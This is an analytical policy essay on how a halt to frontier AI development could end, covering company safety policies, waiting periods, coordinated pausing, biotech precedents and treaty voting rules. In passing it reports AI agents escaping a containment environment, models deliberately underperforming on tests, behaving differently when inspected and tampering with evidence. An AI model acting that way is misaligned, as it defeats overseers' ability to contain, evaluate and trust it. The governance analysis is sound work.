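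Theft would also weaken the case for a cautious restart. Westover estimates that the United States leads China by several months, and that the real lead is larger than it looks because much Chinese progress depends on American advances. A developer with a secure lead can stop to investigate a warning sign, but if rivals can copy its work, each delay shrinks its lead further.

These dangers begin before anyone deploys a new model. The weights are worth stealing as soon as training produces a capable system, and the research can be valuable even earlier. Companies would therefore need good security before training restarts, but they could add some safeguards for customers later.

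Current security does not seem good enough. Westover judges that nation states could steal research advances from AI companies, and links to press reports of outsiders getting into Anthropic's systems. In one case, the intruders said it took them less than 12 hours. Getting into a company's systems is not the same as copying its best model, but a foreign intelligence service would have more time and money than these intruders. Companies must also guard against their own AI. The OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face breach escaped from an environment meant to contain them.

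A halt would give companies time to improve their security. Westover suggests it might be better to continue until AI can help secure the companies' systems, and then stop to do that work. Models at the self-improvement threshold could probably help a great deal, if people could trust them with access to the systems they were protecting.

An exit condition could require each company to withstand months of attacks by government hackers. As with other adversarial tests, the result would depend partly on the attackers' skill. The requirement would probably be popular, since 70% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey supported mandatory cybersecurity to keep foreign governments out, and 14% opposed it.

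Strict security conflicts somewhat with the other conditions. Broad scientific agreement requires many outsiders to examine the evidence, and a treaty may require foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues say one drawback of their own proposal is that verification could leak sensitive information. Companies could publish test results and methods while keeping weights and training recipes secret, but some safety claims would be hard to check without access to that information.

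### Misuse and unemployment

Scher and colleagues' draft also makes the end of the treaty depend on "strong misuse and proliferation controls". Finke suggests testing this either by counting incidents with existing systems or by requiring at least one model above a certain level of capability that produces no harmful output when well-paid testers attack it for a fixed time. The second test would be more informative about new systems, though the public may still break defences that hired testers could not. Developers would also have to secure the model weights, because anyone who stole them could bypass the safeguards against misuse.

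To address unemployment, Finke suggests that each government submit a report on how it would deal with advanced AI, including rapid job losses, and publish plans for how it would act internationally. Anyone could check whether a government had filed its report, but governments often miss such deadlines. Finke notes that under the Paris climate agreement, only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their national plans by September 2025, seven months after they were due. A government could also file a plan it did not intend to fund.

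A law already in force, such as one that extends unemployment insurance, would be better evidence of preparation than a report. But a law would be harder to pass, and nobody knows how many jobs a restart would eliminate.

Unemployment affects public consent, so governments may have to deal with it even if the exit rule doesn't mention it. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders report, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority, and roughly as many wanted it to keep AI under human control.

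### Whether these conditions belong in the exit rule

Each added condition makes a restart less likely, including for reasons unrelated to losing control of AI. If six conditions each independently had an 80% chance of holding after ten years, the chance of all six holding would be only about 26%. In practice the conditions would not be independent, since agreement among scientists would probably persuade much of the public, but each one would still lower the chance of a restart.

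Ball also expects the many established businesses and professions that AI threatens to use any broad approval system as a "cudgel" against change. A rule meant to prevent catastrophe might then grow to require that a model cause no job losses, which could keep safe and valuable systems out of use indefinitely.

Supporters can reply that these harms are among the reasons for halting. The text accompanying the Statement lists "human economic obsolescence" and national security risks alongside extinction. Scher and colleagues, whose main concern is misaligned AI, argue that a halt would also address misuse and mass unemployment, and that people may support it for those reasons alone. Many people do seem to have priorities other than misalignment. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. A coalition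 that needed these people's support to start a halt could hardly call their concerns irrelevant to ending it.

Some campaigners now ask for less. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, urged governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement "until the research to make it safe has been done". That demand does not separately require public consent or social preparation. It is simpler to satisfy than the Statement, but it would give little assurance to people who fear unemployment.

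The reply is convincing for security and misuse. More capable models are more attractive to thieves and more useful to attackers, and the damage can cross borders. A stolen model can also escape human control, so security is hardly separate from the concern about losing control. The reply is weaker for unemployment. Existing AI would stay in use during a halt and could keep displacing workers, so if a restart required meeting a target for the unemployment rate, those systems or a recession might prevent it. Governments could at least meet a requirement to prepare for job losses.

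Governments could also handle much of the employment problem outside the exit rule. A country that was not ready could restrict the use of new systems at home without stopping other countries from resuming research. It might still lose jobs to foreign competitors that used the systems, so its government would have some reason to insist on a common condition.

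## Restart decisions by companies, auditors and national governments

Someone has to decide whether the conditions for ending a pause have been met. In the United States, that decision would currently fall mostly to the AI companies, under safety policies that they write and can change. Several proposals would give it to an outside auditor or a government agency instead.

### What the companies require of themselves

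Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold at a doubled pace of progress, which the company meets as soon as it expects the doubling, even if it has not yet observed it. The company also meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In the policy's example, computing power and better algorithms together would normally give a 9-fold gain in a year, and an 81-fold gain at double the pace.

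Past the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments, and will publish its findings. But under the plan, development can continue before any of this is done.

The policy's recommendations for the whole industry come closer to an exit condition. They call for a developer to make a strong argument that even a team backed by a major state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the models have dangerous goals. By then AI may have done much of the underlying research, so analysts should consider whether AI systems have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic writes of these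 recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic did promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, reasoning that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

The chief executive and a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The decision needs explicit approval from both bodies only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk. Outside reviewers get the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment publicly.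 They cannot block the decision, and their comments may arrive after it has been made.

A rival's progress can loosen Anthropic's obligations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, it promises to delay development until it has a strong safety argument. It also makes commitments that apply if it is confident that other developers are meeting the same standard. Neither promise applies in a close race with a less careful rival, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

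OpenAI's rule is stricter as written. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if the company never plans to release it. For self-improvement, that level means either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Once a model reaches this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard.

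*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this threshold is too permissive and hard to measure. At five times the 2024 pace, a company could train several new generations of models in the months it takes to confirm the speed-up. The essay proposes that OpenAI halt earlier, once a model can complete half of the tasks that take a person two months, and that an independent body do the measuring.

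An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported. The company promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

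The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that substantially accelerates AI research and a higher one for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team doing such research. The company reviews a safety case before it releases a model at either level or uses it internally on a large scale. In 2025 it warned that its adoption of the framework's protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

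| Company | What lets work continue | Who signs off | Effect of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nothing further; safety plans run alongside development | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Promises to delay apply only with a clear lead, or if rivals meet the same standard |
| OpenAI | Safeguards that meet the Critical standard | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | May relax its requirements |
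| Google DeepMind | An internal review of a safety case | A company governance body | Adoption may depend on what others do |

Of the three, only OpenAI has an explicit duty to halt at the self-improvement threshold, and it may not keep it in its present form. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework once its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. Some revision was sensible, since much of the document dated from 2023. But an exit condition binds a company only weakly if the company can revise it just as it starts to cost money.

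### Anthropic's threshold finding

Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its threshold is the first practical test of such a policy. In its original securities filing, on October 26, the company warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. A week later it added that this had already happened. The November 10 version included the finding that the threshold had been met and dropped a sentence saying that none of the company's current models exceeded it.

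Zinner notes that a day earlier Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the finding rested on future models, but the filing does not specify which models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. An early finding lets safety measures start before the danger arrives, but outsiders have little to check it against.

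In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from the unredacted report that the company's own numbers implied a factor of 1.97, which shows how much can depend on a small difference. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold at that time.

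METR's role in these studies was in some ways similar to an auditor's role in a restart decision, though METR could not block development. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers could tell when important evidence was missing. An auditor approving a restart would need at least the same right to disclose redactions, and preferably also the right to show the evidence to a regulator.

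The finding did not by itself stop any work. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications", and Zinner found no separate announcement of it in the company's newsroom. The policy's plans for logging, security and alignment testing now apply, and an outside party must review any heavily redacted risk report on models past the threshold. A month earlier, Anthropic had promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The first concrete restrictions came on November 30, in Dario Amodei's second essay on pacing.

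### Amodei's waiting periods

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a general plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with roughly the access of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a global arrangement. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

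The November essay adds a waiting period, which Amodei wants written into law. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified government agency could lengthen the period substantially. Amodei aims to prevent recursive self-improvement that runs without human intervention or understanding.

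Anthropic is trying a 14-day pause for each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", according to the rule quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The pause covers only research aimed at making future models more capable, so the company can use the time, and the new model, for safety work. Häggström considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. Over six generations of models, the pauses would total only 84 days.

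The company has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and denied that any incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved to safety-related projects. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and will extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory in January.

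Anthropic's 14-day restriction expires on schedule, regardless of what anyone learns about the model in the meantime. The legal waiting period would also expire on schedule unless the agency acted, so the company could proceed if the agency were deadlocked or understaffed. The pretraining delay has a minimum length, after which ending it depends on evidence of satisfactory progress, but Anthropic has published no standard for such progress and will judge its own results. It is also under some commercial pressure, since it listed its shares in November and they briefly fell below the offer price.

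Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a company has stopped anything. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a pretence. Evaluators embedded in the company could settle the question more reliably if they were free to publish their findings.

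Forecasters expect modest effects. Lifland estimates that a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's version, if applied throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue.

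Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day one by 37 days. The delay would be small because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, the agency would need a much longer waiting period to gain that much time.

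Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training, internal use or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Such a block would presumably end once the company had improved its safety and security enough for the model's capabilities. He asks for a well-defined administrative process that avoids arbitrary or secret judgements. Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that officials can avoid contested judgements, because nobody can measure the risk well.

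Federal permission might not settle whether a company can restart. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to set stricter rules. A state could then keep a restriction after the federal government had lifted its own. Companies would also remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they had complied with the law. That gives a company some reason to be careful about restarting even with permission, though liability would matter little after a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it.

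### Coordinated pausing

A company that pauses alone can lose ground to its competitors. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way for developers to stop and restart together:

1. Developers or auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further training of it, along with the development and release of similar models.
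3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, ideally under the supervision of a third party.
5. Developers resume once they reach certain safety thresholds.

During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and would not publish related research. Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether developers should stop doing that research. The question matters a great deal at the self-improvement threshold, because AI systems that kept doing the research in private would add to the overhang.

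Alaga and Schuett call the conditions for stopping and restarting "two sides of the same coin", but they suggest a higher standard for restarting. A model might have to pass a harder and more varied set of tests than the ones it failed. That makes sense, because developers could otherwise adjust a model until it just passed the original tests. Alaga and Schuett do not define either threshold. They expect whoever decides to need discretion, since technical, social and organisational factors would all matter.

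They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who makes that decision.

| Version | Who monitors the pause | Who decides on resumption |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that all the developers hire | The auditor |
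| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's recommendation |

A voluntary pause is the easiest kind to start and to abandon. Developers whose models have not failed a test will probably want to resume before the developer whose model did, and nothing stops them. Once one restarts, the others have a reason to follow before finishing their own investigations.

A contract makes resumption a joint decision. But a developer could break the contract and pay the penalty, which might be worthwhile for a company about to overtake its rivals. A collective vote on when to resume might also violate antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each company could instead make a separate agreement with an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum.

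Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor particularly promising because it could apply the same tests to every company. No developer could resume without its permission. But it would hold great power over companies that also pay for its work, and a mistaken refusal could cost them billions of dollars. If each company instead chose its own auditor, the auditors would struggle to agree on a common standard, and a developer that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

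Only the legal version binds a developer that refuses to join. It also gives the decision to a body that answers to the public, which Alaga and Schuett consider important if AI seriously threatens public safety. The auditor would still supply the technical judgement. Amodei proposes a similar division, in which licensed outside organisations could test models, which the government would have the power to block.

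The scheme does not fully fit a halt at the self-improvement threshold, because it assumes that a particular model has failed a test and that its developer can repair the fault. Under Anthropic's definition, a company can cross the threshold because its whole research programme is moving too fast, even if no single model is faulty. An auditor would then have to decide whether the programme was safe to resume.

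### Bills in Congress

Bills in the US Congress differ in what they would stop and in how the restriction would end. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a Department of Energy programme to test advanced AI. Developers could not release an advanced system unless they took part in the programme and gave the department the information it asked for. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

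Under that bill, a company could release a system if it cooperated with the tests, even if the system did not pass them. The department would use the results to advise Congress on permanent rules. The restriction would cover only systems made available outside the company, so a developer could keep using an unreleased model to build its successor. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

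Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on building new AI data centres that would last until the United States has national safeguards for AI. Ending the moratorium would require further legislation, so it would continue if Congress failed to agree. A new law would show that politicians had reached an agreement, which is closer to public consent than to a finding that AI is safe. The moratorium would limit the growth of computing power, but companies could still automate research in their existing data centres.

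### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Biologists have twice stopped a line of research over safety fears and then restarted it. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that a modified bacterium could escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments with genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments with DNA from animal viruses.

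Under the letter's terms, the deferral would last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or had developed adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The work could therefore resume before anyone knew how dangerous it was, provided that containment was adequate.

In February 1975, about 140 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, California, with lawyers and journalists, to discuss the paused research on recombinant DNA. The scientists had little direct evidence about the hazards, so they ranked experiments by estimated risk and matched each level to a degree of containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities. For riskier work they also wanted weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Most of the research resumed on that basis, but they agreed to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments, such as those using DNA from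 highly dangerous pathogens.

This mainly had to convince other biologists, many of whom wanted to do the experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the recommendations into formal guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound scientists with NIH grants, and private companies followed them voluntarily.

In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a high-containment laboratory, did not accept the scientists' decision and imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments. A review board of local residents spent months questioning experts on both sides. It concluded that the work could go ahead with some extra precautions, and the council passed an ordinance allowing this in early 1977. Ordinary citizens had been able to judge a technical case, and their approval carried more authority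 than the scientists' own.

Over the next few years, experiments and experience suggested that the original fears were exaggerated. The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH repeatedly relaxed its guidelines. This is the most encouraging precedent for a restart, but luck played a part, because the hazard turned out to be small. The restart also relied on containment that scientists could test without knowing what a foreign gene might do inside a weakened bacterium, by checking that the bacterium died outside the laboratory. An AI system capable of research, by contrast, may look for ways around its containment, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face breach.

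The biologists at Asilomar also had less money at stake than AI companies would. The biotechnology industry had barely begun in 1975, so few of them stood to lose a fortune if the deferral lasted another year.

### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

The second case concerned experiments, often called gain-of-function research, that make viruses more dangerous in order to study how pandemics might arise. Influenza researchers had first tried a voluntary pause, announcing in January 2012 a 60-day halt to work on making bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The halt lasted about a year because governments needed much more time to review their rules.

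In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new government funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The pause would end when the government completed a broad review and adopted a new policy. During the pause, the NIH exempted some projects, including some it considered important for public health.

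The review took more than three years. A contractor studied the risks and benefits at length, and a federal advisory board held public meetings. In 2016 the board concluded that only a small share of the research needed extra oversight. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause that December, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing proposals.

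The pause could end once the government showed that it had a procedure for judging the experiments, even if nobody had shown that they were safe. This left the hard decisions to the review of each project. Under the framework, a panel within the department would consider whether a proposed experiment was scientifically sound, whether its benefits justified its risks, whether safer methods could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely.

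Governments could restart AI development in the same way, lifting a general halt once they had a competent agency to approve each new training run. This condition is far easier to meet than a proof of safety, and it avoids holding back every project until the most dangerous one is acceptable. However, the protection then depends on the quality of the reviews, and critics had reason to doubt those of the earlier panel. It met in private and reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years, partly because the agency that funded the research also chose which proposals to send to the panel.

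The COVID-19 pandemic revived the dispute over what counted as gain-of-function research and whether the rules had missed dangerous work. The government published a broader policy in May 2024. In May 2025, just before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the new policy was ready. The 2017 restart had depended on a review procedure, and the government paused funding again when confidence in that procedure failed.

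## International approval of a restart

A national government can lift only its own restrictions. If several countries halted together, they would also have to agree on when to restart, and each would worry that another's judgement was mistaken or self-interested. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, is one of the most detailed plans for deciding when to restart.

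### The MIRI draft

The draft creates an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, to set policy and approve inspections of suspected sites. It also creates a Coalition Technical Body to track chips, monitor training and maintain the detailed limits. The council appoints and can recall the technical body's Director-General, who serves a four-year term, renewable once.

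Under the opening limits, nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or use more than 10²³ to train an existing one further. Any permitted run above 10²² needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. These limits are low compared with past training runs. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft puts the number of models above 10²⁵ at about 30 by 2025. The first increases in the cap could therefore return developers to computing power they have used before, although better algorithms would let them train more capable models with it.

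The technical body proposes changes to the limits, and either council member, China or the United States, can veto them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change some limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it by consensus. Either country could therefore end an emergency tightening after 30 days, and could block a relaxation indefinitely.

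Because the cap is a technical limit, the two governments could raise it in steps without amending the treaty. The technical body can also exempt particular kinds of training that it considers safe, even above the cap, so a restart could begin with a single exemption. Permitting superintelligence would require an amendment, which takes effect as soon as the council agrees. Other governments can suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote unless they join the council. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can respond quickly to changes in AI, but this would leave most of the countries exposed to a bad restart without a vote on it.

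The treaty has no end date. A party can leave because of extraordinary events, but it must give 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends. During that year it must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. This addresses a weakness in Finke's plan, which lets a departing country keep its data centres, but it is hard to see who would make the United States or China give up its chips. If a country that has left later works towards superintelligence, the remaining parties may respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge, however, that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

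None of the fifteen articles sets a condition for ending the pause. The accompanying report suggests requiring a consensus on alignment methods, controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. Another condition is that the alignment research field has a years-long record of solving alignment problems.

World leaders might also want progress on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. These conditions are only suggestions, so the two governments could legally lift the restrictions if none were met, or keep them if all were. The track record is a useful addition to consensus because outsiders can check whether researchers' earlier predictions came true. During the halt, though, researchers would build that record mostly on models below the cap.

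### Who should have the final word

The MIRI draft leaves the decision to governments, with experts proposing and monitoring. The parties could instead agree in advance to be bound by an expert council's finding. This would protect the decision from lobbying and from bargaining over unrelated issues. But it would require governments to accept the council's view of how much risk is tolerable, which Finke expects to discourage some from signing.

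Governments can also disable a body whose rulings they dislike. A World Trade Organization ruling on appeal binds the countries in a dispute unless every member country agrees to reject it. The United States objected to how the appeals body used this power and blocked new appointments to it until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear appeals. If an AI council were disabled in the same way, the treaty's default rule would determine whether the halt continued. A binding council seems most workable for narrow questions, such as whether a system has passed a test the parties chose beforehand.

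With an advisory council, experts publish a finding and governments then vote. Each government keeps control of its decision, but any that wants to restart against the advice has to do so openly. A government may still override the advice, or pressure the experts before they report. The parties could limit this by requiring both a favourable finding and a successful vote. Experts could then block a restart they considered unsafe but could not force one on reluctant governments. I expect this rule would prolong the halt somewhat, since either group could delay the restart.

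In a third design, which Scher and colleagues mention but do not adopt, new AI chips would work only with the approval of several parties. Each party would hold a secret digital key. Before a restricted training run, the parties would examine the evidence, and those that approved would use their keys to sign a licence for particular chips and a set period. The chips would check the signatures before running, and would stop when the licence expired unless the parties renewed it. The designers would still have to choose a voting rule, such as requiring every key or only four out of five.

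Scher and colleagues also suggest mutual kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. If governments do nothing, chips with a kill switch keep running, whereas chips with an expiring licence stop.

Shared control would make a decision much harder to defy, because a government would have to disable the locks as well as violate the treaty. It would not help anyone judge whether a restart was safe. A government could withhold its key to win a trade concession, or shut down a rival's computing in a military crisis. To limit that danger, the locks would have to cover large training runs without affecting the ordinary use of AI in hospitals and businesses.

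The hardware needed for shared control of a restart is not ready. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips could resist determined tampering by their owners. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop locks able to withstand a capable government that feared getting caught. Manufacturers would then need more time to build new chips or modify old ones. Parties that wanted shared control at the restart would have to begin this work early in the halt or before it.

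### An illustrative example of voting rules

Suppose five parties vote on a proposed restart. Each approves a safe restart with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3, and their judgements are independent. These numbers are illustrative.

Under a unanimity rule, a safe restart passes with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and an unsafe one with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.2%. For the other rules, the probability of passing is the sum of the probabilities of every outcome with enough approvals.

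| Approvals needed | Safe restarts that pass | Unsafe restarts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 99% | 16% |
| Four of five | 92% | 3% |
| All five | 59% | 0.2% |

The right number of approvals to require depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Four of five looks like a good compromise. Requiring all five would block another 33% of safe restarts in order to stop another 2.8% of unsafe ones. If safe and unsafe proposals are equally common, the stricter rule is worthwhile only if approving an unsafe restart is at least 12 times as bad as rejecting a safe one. Someone who thinks an unsafe restart could cause human extinction would easily accept that ratio.

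The parties can also vote again. If they judged the proposal afresh and independently each time, 83% of safe restarts would pass within two votes under unanimity, so a wrong rejection may only delay the restart. Repeated votes also give unsafe proposals more chances. Over ten votes, an unsafe restart would pass at least once with probability 83% under a simple majority, 27% if four approvals were needed, and 2% under unanimity. A treaty with a low voting threshold should therefore restrict how often a failed proposal can return. In practice, a government that wrongly refuses once may keep refusing, and further votes would then help much less.

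Unanimity gives strong protection in this example because five parties rarely make the same mistake independently. If all five relied on one safety report and always voted alike, every voting rule would allow 90% of safe restarts and 30% of unsafe ones. Even if they relied on the common report only half the time, unanimity would allow about 15% of unsafe restarts, compared with 0.2% if they always judged independently.

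Sharing data can still be worthwhile because it may make each party's judgement more accurate. The parties could share raw test results but have separate teams record their conclusions before comparing them. The teams would then be less likely to copy each other, though they could still miss the same flaw if they used the same methods.

Governments may also vote together because they are allies or because their companies would profit from a restart. If three of the five parties always followed either the United States or China, only two judgements would be independent. A unanimity rule would then approve 81% of safe restarts and 9% of unsafe ones. The original two-member council in the MIRI draft would give the same result, so adding members would improve safety only if the new members were willing to disagree with the United States and China.

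A party may also decide regardless of the evidence. If one of the five always refused, a unanimity rule would block every restart, while a rule requiring four approvals would still allow 66% of safe restarts. If one always approved, a simple majority rule would allow 35% of unsafe restarts, up from 16%.

A unanimity rule can also lead governments to ignore their own doubts. A government's vote affects the outcome only when the other four approve, and their approval is evidence of safety. Using the numbers above, and assuming the restart was initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, a government that had judged it unsafe but knew the other four had judged it safe should still put the chance of safety at 92%, and might therefore approve. But if every government reasoned this way, their approvals would no longer reflect independent judgements, and the protection would disappear.

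### Distrust of a rival's evidence

The country proposing a restart will often be the one that expects to gain most. Its companies would build the system, run many of the tests and have reason to hide bad results. A government that was behind would have reason to exaggerate faults, since doing so could hold back the leader. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so each government could plausibly suspect the other of arguing for whatever helps it compete.

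Evidence offered in good faith can also be wrong. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on AI governance notes that tests are not very reliable even within one country, partly because models may deliberately underperform. If a safety report turned out to be false, a rival government might not be able to tell deception from an innocent mistake.

Countries may also oppose a restart on military grounds, which better testing would not resolve. An aligned system may serve a country's armed forces, and proof of its alignment could then show a rival that it is a dependable weapon. China might accept every American safety result and still oppose a restart, and the United States might respond to Chinese results in the same way. The two countries would need separate agreements on military use, or on sharing the new systems, before a finding of safety could be enough for both to approve a restart.

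### Checking evidence without revealing secrets

The MIRI draft protects secrets mainly by limiting what inspectors can take away. Before a monitored training run, the developer must give the technical body's staff supervised, logged access to its code and data. Inspectors cannot remove data or storage devices from the site. The technical body can also test finished models at its own facilities and give governments a summary of the results. Governments get access to models they did not train only if the owner agrees.

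Another article conflicts with this arrangement by requiring the technical body to pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Because the body can also demand copies of models during and after training, this rule, taken literally, could give each government its rival's most valuable models. Negotiators would have to make the protection of models take precedence.

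Under a stricter procedure, the developer could first record a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. Inspectors would then run their own tests in a sealed facility that both sides had examined, and only the results that both sides had agreed to release would leave the building. Later, inspectors would check that the model in use had the same fingerprint, to ensure that the developer had not substituted a different one.

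Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment to measure weapons plutonium inside a closed container. Lights on the equipment showed whether the contents met agreed criteria, without displaying the secret measurements. The countries never put the system into routine use, but prototypes showed that inspectors could check some facts about a secret object without learning the rest.

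This approach suits a question with a fixed answer, such as whether a model passes a given test, but it works less well for a search for hidden aims, because auditors need to follow up strange answers and may need to examine the model's internal activity. The more freedom they have, the more they could learn about how to build the model. Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, since a developer that saw them could train the model to pass. Each side could build trust in the other's auditors by testing them on deliberately flawed models.

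### Why alignment is harder to verify than a compute cap

Inspectors can check a compute cap largely by finding chips and measuring their use. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Their draft therefore allows groups of up to 16 such chips to go unmonitored and requires larger groups to be in declared facilities. Satellites can spot the largest data centres by their size, heat and power lines, while sales records can help find smaller ones.

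Under the draft, a party can request an inspection of a suspected site, and the host must grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision. But that decision requires consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Scher and colleagues model the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but there an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it. The draft relies on the two countries' intelligence services to partly compensate for this weakness.

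Alignment is harder to verify than a compute cap because it has no unit to measure. Inspectors would have to predict how a system will behave in situations nobody has tried, and the system, unlike a chip, might try to mislead them by behaving differently during inspection. One undeclared data centre is enough to prove that a country broke the cap, but no single observation can prove that a model has no hidden aims.

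Inspectors can stop a run before it exceeds a cap on computing power, but they can test the resulting model only if the run goes ahead. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but they chose to limit computing power because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. A careful restart would therefore need two approvals, one to train the new model under containment and another to use it.

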